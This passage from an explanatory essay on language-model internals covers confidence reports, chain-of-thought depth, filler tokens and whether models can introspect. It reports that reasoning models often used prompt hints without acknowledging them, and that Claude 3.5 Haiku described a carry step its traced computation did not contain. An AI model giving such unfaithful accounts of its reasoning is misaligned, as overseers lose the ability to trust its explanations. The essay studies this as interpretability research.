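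The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and with other question sets. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, transplanting the activation at the line break still shifted the stated confidence. Replacing that activation with an average had little effect, because the reasoning tokens also contained information about confidence.

### What the stated confidence is based on

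A model stating its confidence might be reporting how probable the words of its answer were. It can't read the final scores, but lower layers could contain a forecast of them. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

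They also tested the colon directly before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token. A probe could weakly predict the later confidence rating from the activation there, but steering, patching or averaging out that activation had no effect on the rating. Adding the confidence vectors at the answer's first token also had no effect, but adding them at its last token changed the rating.

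This makes sense if the model is judging the answer as a whole. A judgement of "Houston" can't form before "Houston" has been sampled, and an answer of several tokens isn't complete until the last one. When Gemma outputs "almost certain", it is therefore mainly reporting an assessment of the finished answer. The rating is much weaker evidence of how strongly the model favoured that answer when it began writing.

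## What changes when a model writes its intermediate results down?

Once a model has written "Houston", the word becomes input, and every layer can process it from the next position on. The same is true of intermediate results. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can write "Dallas is in Texas" before naming the capital, rather than working out the state without writing it down. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and reasoning models write long ones before they answer hard questions.

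### A late result returns to the first layer

Suppose the six-layer model forms "Texas" in layer 5 but stores the fact about Austin in layer 3. If it has to name the capital straight away, it will probably fail, because "Texas" arrives too late for layer 3. If it writes the state first, the result takes a different route:

1. At the last word of "Dallas is in", layer 5 adds "Texas" to the residual stream, and layer 6 passes it on to the scores.
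2. The software draws "Texas" and adds it to the text.
3. The embedding of "Texas" enters the stack at the next position, below layer 1.
4. Layer 3 can now look up Austin, and three more layers remain above it.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to 0.

Writing a result down also puts it in a form the model can use. A "Texas" that the model writes has the same embedding as one that the user types, so the model receives it as it would in the question "What is the capital of Texas?" This probably helps explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts could usually combine two facts in writing but not silently.

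If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from $L$ to

$$L \times (T + 1)$$

With GPT-3's 96 layers and ten written tokens, the maximum is 1,056 steps. Real chains use far fewer, because many written words don't contain a result that the next step needs.

### What a token leaves behind

Each token a model writes can carry only a little information back to its first layer, at most about 17 bits. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models studied in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), have activations that are vectors of about 7,000 numbers. At 16 bits per number, writing out one such vector in full would take about 6,600 tokens.

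Writing down an intermediate result can lose relevant information, though a model rarely needs to pass on the whole vector. For example, a model might be uncertain which state Dallas is in, because there is also a Dallas in Oregon. The written token "Texas" is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%, so the lowest layers at the next position get no information about that uncertainty. Higher layers may still get it from the cache, provided it was computed in a layer below them. The model could also write "probably Texas", if it has learned to do that.

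### How much written steps add in theory

Complexity theory describes fairly precisely what a transformer gains from writing down intermediate results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers by how many tokens they may write before answering, as a function of the input length $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
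|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC$^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can compute, and some harder problems |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC$^0$ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow faster than some power of the input length. Each gate may read any number of inputs and check whether most of them are on. Such circuits can count and add. A finite-state machine keeps one of a fixed number of states and updates it with each new symbol, and most researchers believe that TC$^0$ circuits can't simulate every such machine. The random walk on a grid is a task for a finite-state machine.

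*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* explains why a few written tokens add so little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains. A wide, shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from the tokens before it. For an input of $n = 1{,}000$ symbols, ten is about $\log_2 n$, so checking every chain takes only about as many copies of the circuit as there are symbols. With 1,000 written tokens, the number of possible chains has 302 digits, which is far too many to try.

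The same paper proves that a transformer writing $T$ tokens can compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can. The proof uses one token per gate. At each position, attention fetches the values of the two gates that feed the next gate, the MLP computes that gate's value, and the model writes it down.

These results depend on idealized models. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with text length. To prove what written steps make possible, they also assume attention that averages evenly over the positions it selects, attention that excludes the current position, and a slightly modified form of normalization. The limits on a model's abilities hold without these three assumptions. In the construction with gates, precision stays fixed, but the position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own model. The claims about finite-state machines also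 rest on an unproven conjecture that TC$^0$ is smaller than the class NC$^1$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, still places essentially everything known about transformers without written steps inside TC$^0$.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, but small models do show the expected pattern. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* trained models to combine a series of reorderings of five objects. Models that wrote down the intermediate orders solved the task well, while those that didn't mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing one of five positions. The models without written steps had received the same intermediate orders as training labels, so extra information in the training data doesn't explain the difference.

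He and colleagues found that the chain has to be detailed enough. Their small models multiplied up to 128 group elements perfectly when they wrote the running product after each element, but did no better than chance when they wrote it less often. Limited depth can't fully explain this failure, at least where the gaps were short, because their four-layer models could track about 30 elements in a single pass when trained differently. The models seem to have failed to learn a computation that they had enough layers to perform.

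### Taking the written steps away

To see how much large models rely on what they write, He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They then replaced the reasoning with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On AIME24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

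A finished chain of thought usually contains the answer, so replacing it removes the answer as well as the steps. Given only the first half of its reasoning on AIME24, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems correctly, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems. The large losses from replacing the chain therefore show that the models couldn't redo the work in one pass, but not that each written step contributed to the answer.

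*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers left the written steps intact and disrupted the silent ones. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5's activations at each token across a band of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely fell.

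The researchers also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. It held up substantially better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. The researchers conclude that writing puts intermediate results in the text, so the model has to keep less in its activations.

This fits the depth rule, but the method may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers spared any token among the ten most likely outputs so that the intervention wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its next word. It therefore leaves "21" intact when the model is about to write it, but may remove it when the model needs the number without writing it. Still, once "21" is written, the model can use it from the first layer up, regardless of how much the intervention removed at earlier positions.

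### Why dots can help

If a chain of thought helps because of what it contains, replacing it with meaningless tokens should remove the benefit. Early test results were consistent with this. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than without them on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

Newer results differ. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to about 12 percentage points. Smaller models tended to gain the most, and padding tokens did severe harm to most of the models when there were more than 64 of them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports gains of up to 13 points among 13 frontier models. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer and obtained these improvements:

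| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Find a letter in the name of an unstated city or element | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Each dot adds a column to the six-layer table but no row, so the gain must come from work that the model can spread over several positions. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, a model has to find 74 and 6 and then add them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the model can do them at different dots, and only the addition has to come in a higher layer.

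In Brauer and colleagues' data, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

The equations are more surprising, because each step needs the previous result. But the chain has only a few steps, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so depth may not have been the main obstacle. With one position, the model has to hold the equations, the intermediate values and the answer in the same vector. More positions could reduce the competition between them. The lens results partly support this explanation. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without them, but across more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

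To check whether the answer depended on the dots, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the model used what it had computed at the dots, though it usually didn't rely on them alone.

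Filler also helps when the model writes it. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 improved from 28.7% to 39.2% on the equations when it wrote 25 dots. Each dot goes back in at the first layer, but it is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it doesn't carry any intermediate result back.

Extra computation doesn't explain every gain. In one multiplication test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the filler couldn't attend to any earlier text, and so had no access to the numbers being multiplied. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention. The type of filler also matters. Lists of animals or colours made Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fall from about 90% to almost nothing, because the model abandoned the short answer format.

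Repeating the question is, in principle, a more useful kind of filler. In "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", the word "capital" can't attend to "Dallas", which comes later. If the question is repeated, each word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* mentions a 2025 test by Ryan Greenblatt in which recent frontier models benefited from repeated questions without special training. However, the limit that He and colleagues proved for filler also applies to a repeated question, because the second copy contains no result that the model had to work out.

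### Reading one's own notes

When a model has written "21, then 42, then 49" and a user asks about its second step, the model can answer "42" by rereading the text. The report is likely to be accurate regardless of how late in the forward pass the model computed 42. But it fails Lindsey's internality criterion because it relies on the written text, which the user could also read. It therefore provides little evidence about the model's access to its own activations.

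He and colleagues prove a similar result about the final answer. The model produces it in one pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit that sees only the question and the finished chain can do equally well. Reading the chain is often very simple. When they shuffled its sentences, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

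The model does have access to its cached states at the written tokens, which an outside reader lacks. These states can contain more information than the words, as the MEMENTO models suggested when they performed worse after a cache rebuild. To test whether a self-report uses this extra information, a researcher could give the same transcript to a second model and ask it the same question. If the second model answers equally well, the first model's report is no evidence of special access.

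When a model writes dots instead of intermediate results, it has no notes to reread. Brauer and colleagues could still recover the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases by applying the logit lens and having another language model interpret the output. They didn't examine whether the models themselves could report these values.

### What the notes leave out

A chain of thought has to contain the intermediate results that a long calculation needs, but it doesn't have to contain everything that influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt with a difficult multiple-choice question also includes a remark that the answer is C. The remark can make the model more likely to answer C within a single forward pass. The model can then write a page of reasoning that ends in C without mentioning the remark.

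In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into prompts and checked whether reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it in their written reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, in many tests the models revealed the hint less than 20% of the time, although the rate was substantially higher in some settings. Those models are now more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

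The lack of within-token feedback can't explain these omissions. The hint is part of the prompt, so it enters at the first layer, and every layer at every later position can read it. The model also has thousands of output tokens in which to mention the hint, and whether it does depends on what it has learned to write.

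## Why do models' accounts of how they reached an answer often differ from what they did?

Written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. A model's later explanation can also include steps that never happened. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a simple case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59.

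### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku is a small Anthropic model from October 2024. To find out how it adds, the researchers built a more readable copy of it, in which 30 million features replace the neurons in the MLPs, and traced which features led to the answer. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found two paths that work in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this feeds into a feature for a sum near 92.
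2. The other path works out the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this feeds into a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The path that finds the last digit works like the table of one-digit sums that people memorize at school. The path that estimates the sum's rough size has no counterpart in the school method. It makes carrying unnecessary, because the rough size and the last digit are enough to determine the sum.

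In a chat, the researchers asked for the sum in one word, and the model wrote "95". When they traced this answer, they found the same set of features. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to get 9.

This account is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But it omits the rough estimate and describes a carry that doesn't appear in the trace.

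The trace could be incomplete. The readable copy reproduces Haiku imperfectly, and the researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They do have direct evidence for the last-digit step, from a prompt that doesn't look like a sum. To complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to supply the year, 1995, which can be found by adding 36 to 1959. The feature for 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

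### Three sources of a self-account

The two paths ran in the pass that produced "95", at the position just before it. The word "carried" in the model's explanation came from a different pass, about twenty tokens later. Under the depth rule, each layer in that later pass could read what lower layers had computed at the earlier position. But the model could also have based its explanation only on the numbers 36, 59 and 95 in the text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a self-explanation is a separate computation and is not guaranteed to use the state behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues report tracing the answer but not the explanation, so we can't tell from their experiment what the explanation depended on.

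As with a report of confidence, the model could have explained its answer by reading a stored state, such as "ends in 5" or "near 92", or by working out the sum again. It may have added 6 and 9 again as it wrote "6+9=15", which made carrying the 1 a sensible next step. The account may therefore describe what the model did while explaining better than what it did while answering.

Or the model could have relied on learned descriptions of how people add. Its training data must contain a huge number of explanations that involve carrying, and hardly any that combine "near 92" with "ends in 5".

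Three experiments could separate these sources:

| Experiment | Stored state | Working it out again | Learned descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the answering pass, swap the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, but keep "95" in the text | The account mentions two 9s or a sum ending in 8 | No change | No change |
| Switch off the addition features only while the model explains | Little change | The numbers in the account go wrong | The described method stays the same |
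| Fine-tune the model on texts in which people add by rounding | No change | No change | The account switches to rounding, though the traced paths stay the same |

A model's account can also draw on more than one source. The simplest reading of Haiku's reply, though untested, is that it described a learned method and filled in newly calculated numbers. Another way to check which source a model uses is to ask why it wrote 1995 in the *Polymer* citation. If it reads its stored states, it should mention adding a 6 and a 9. If it relies on learned descriptions, it should give a reason that suits citations, such as remembering the article.

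Human self-reports also seem to mix sources. In "choice blindness" experiments, people choose one of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, much as Opus 4.1 invented a reason for "bread". A 2021 experiment with a brain-computer interface found that people's reports depended on both internal evidence about their decision and the feedback they received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Models may similarly rely more on learned descriptions when their stored states are hard to read.

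### How much does the lack of feedback explain?

The depth rule limits what Haiku could report. Suppose, using made-up layer numbers, that in a 30-layer model the last digit forms in layer 12, the estimate forms in layer 15, and the model combines them in layer 26. Only layers 27 to 30 can read the combined result, at this token or any later one. Those layers would have to recognize how the model got the sum and put that into words. With so few layers left, the model might well describe the school method instead.

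But this explains only why the model might fail to describe the last step. In the same example, layers 16 to 30 can read the estimate at every later position. The explanation also takes many tokens, so the model could mention the estimate in one pass and the last digit in another, without reading the whole process at once. In the real model, the estimate must also form below the layer that uses it, yet Haiku didn't mention the estimate.

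The estimate may be in a form that is useful for adding but hard to put into words. Line lengths in the J-lens experiments were in such a form until a question required a number. If so, the problem is the format, which training can change.

The model also couldn't read the rules it uses to combine intermediate results, even with feedback. It could read from its cached states that the sum was near 92 and ended in 5, but the rule for combining these into 95 is in the weights, which no layer receives as input. A feedback connection would carry only activations from higher layers to lower ones, so the model would still have to infer its method from the states it could read.

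Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learns to add through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. People who grade a model's answers can't see its activations, so they would probably approve of an explanation that describes carrying, which is a familiar and correct way to add. If engineers gave Haiku a feedback loop and trained it on the same material, it would presumably still describe carrying.

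The lack of feedback probably explains only a small part of the mismatch in this example. Choice blindness is further evidence for this, because people explain choices they never made even though human brains have plenty of feedback. The lack of feedback could matter more for a method whose important steps all happen near the model's final layers.

### Training a model to describe its choices

If training causes most of the mismatch, different training should reduce it without any change to the architecture. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

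They first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each of whom made one type of choice. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and +100, and the agent always chose the option with the higher score:

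$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i \, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the normalized value of attribute $i$ for option $o$. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no guide to his preference.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each agent, without including the weights in the training examples. To find out which weights the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each agent and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The learned weights matched the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match.

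Finally, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as one of the agents and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models made no choices in these conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their own text. The table shows how well their reports correlated with the weights they actually used:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
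| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before the report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after the report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the report training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for 50 agents and tested the models on the other 50. They then swapped the two groups and averaged the results. The last two rows come from 100 new agents whose choices the models had never seen in fine-tuning. The training improved these reports too, so the models had learned more than the weights in the examples. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

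These gains show that training can fix some causes of poor self-accounts. It is less clear what the models' reports were based on. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to report them without inspecting their own processing, and they don't claim that the models introspected. A model could learn that Macbeth likes low ceilings much as it would learn any other fact about him, then use that fact both to choose a condo and to answer a question. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning to use the −100 to +100 scale more consistently.

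The experiment also concerns lasting preferences, whereas the addition account describes steps in a single calculation. A closer test would be to trace a model's methods on many tasks, fine-tune it to describe them correctly, and then ask how it did tasks that weren't in the training. The new tasks would need different methods, because otherwise the model could pass by learning to replace "carried the 1" with another stock phrase.

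### Does the account count as introspection?

The claim about carrying is inaccurate, so it fails Comșa and Shanahan's causal criterion, which requires both accuracy and a causal link. The claim about adding the 6 and the 9 might pass, but only if the last-digit step in the answering pass influenced those words. The first experiment in the table of sources could test whether it did.

Their criterion is deliberately lenient about how a report is produced. They follow philosophers who think that people understand their own minds partly by applying the theories they use to understand others. On this view, Haiku may explain its own addition using what it knows about how people add, but that knowledge doesn't match how Haiku adds.

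A newer model could have the opposite problem and give an accurate explanation that fails the causal criterion. If its training data included Lindsey and colleagues' findings, it might correctly explain that it combines an estimate with a last digit. But if it only repeated what it had learned from that text, its own calculation would have played no part in the explanation.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the causal criterion is too weak. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can now report correctly that you have a fever, and your fever caused the report, but you haven't introspected. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the process that produces the report must be more reliable than any process an outsider without special knowledge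 could use with the same amount of computation or less.

One study tested Comșa and Shanahan's example, in which a model estimates its own temperature setting, on two GPT and two Gemini models. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

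Haiku's account of addition also fails this test. An outsider who sees only "36+59=95" could write the same explanation with as little effort, and it would be just as wrong. But a model that sometimes mentioned the rough estimate could pass, even if it often made mistakes. Without special knowledge, an outsider would have to do something like trace 30 million features to find the estimate, which takes far more work than asking the model. The models trained by Plunkett and colleagues might pass too, but the study compared them only with the original models. A fairer comparison would be with an outsider who sees about ten of a model's choices for each agent and guesses the weights.

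Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the lenient approach. She first objects that introspection needs a subject that persists over time, while the steps of a conversation with a language model are separate events connected only by a text record. If so, no continuing "I" first added the numbers and then explained how. But later answers can also depend on cached states, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed by changing those states while leaving the text alone. Zakharova could reply that cached keys and values are still very different from a person's continuing memories, beliefs and desires, which is harder to dispute.

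Her second objection is that people can be wrong about what they feel, but not about who feels it. If you notice hunger in the usual way, you don't have to ask whether it is yours. Haiku's explanation fits anyone who added the same numbers at school, so we can sensibly ask whether it describes Haiku's calculation or someone else's. This objection works well against accounts that a model bases on text alone, but less well against a report that depends on a stored state, because that state comes from the model's own earlier processing.

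Her third objection is that monitoring internal states is too common to count as introspection. She describes a heating system whose thermostats exchange readings, adjust the temperature in each room and send updates to the owner's phone. Haiku's addition circuit monitors its own results in a similar sense, since higher layers use the estimate to choose the answer. If such monitoring counted as introspection, the model would be introspecting whenever it added, even though its explanation omits the estimate.

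The heating system's updates would come close to meeting the causal criterion, but Haiku's account of carrying doesn't meet it. This supports Zakharova's claim that the criterion is too broad to identify introspection. Accuracy and a causal link to the calculation are still the right things to check if the only question is whether to believe a model's explanation.
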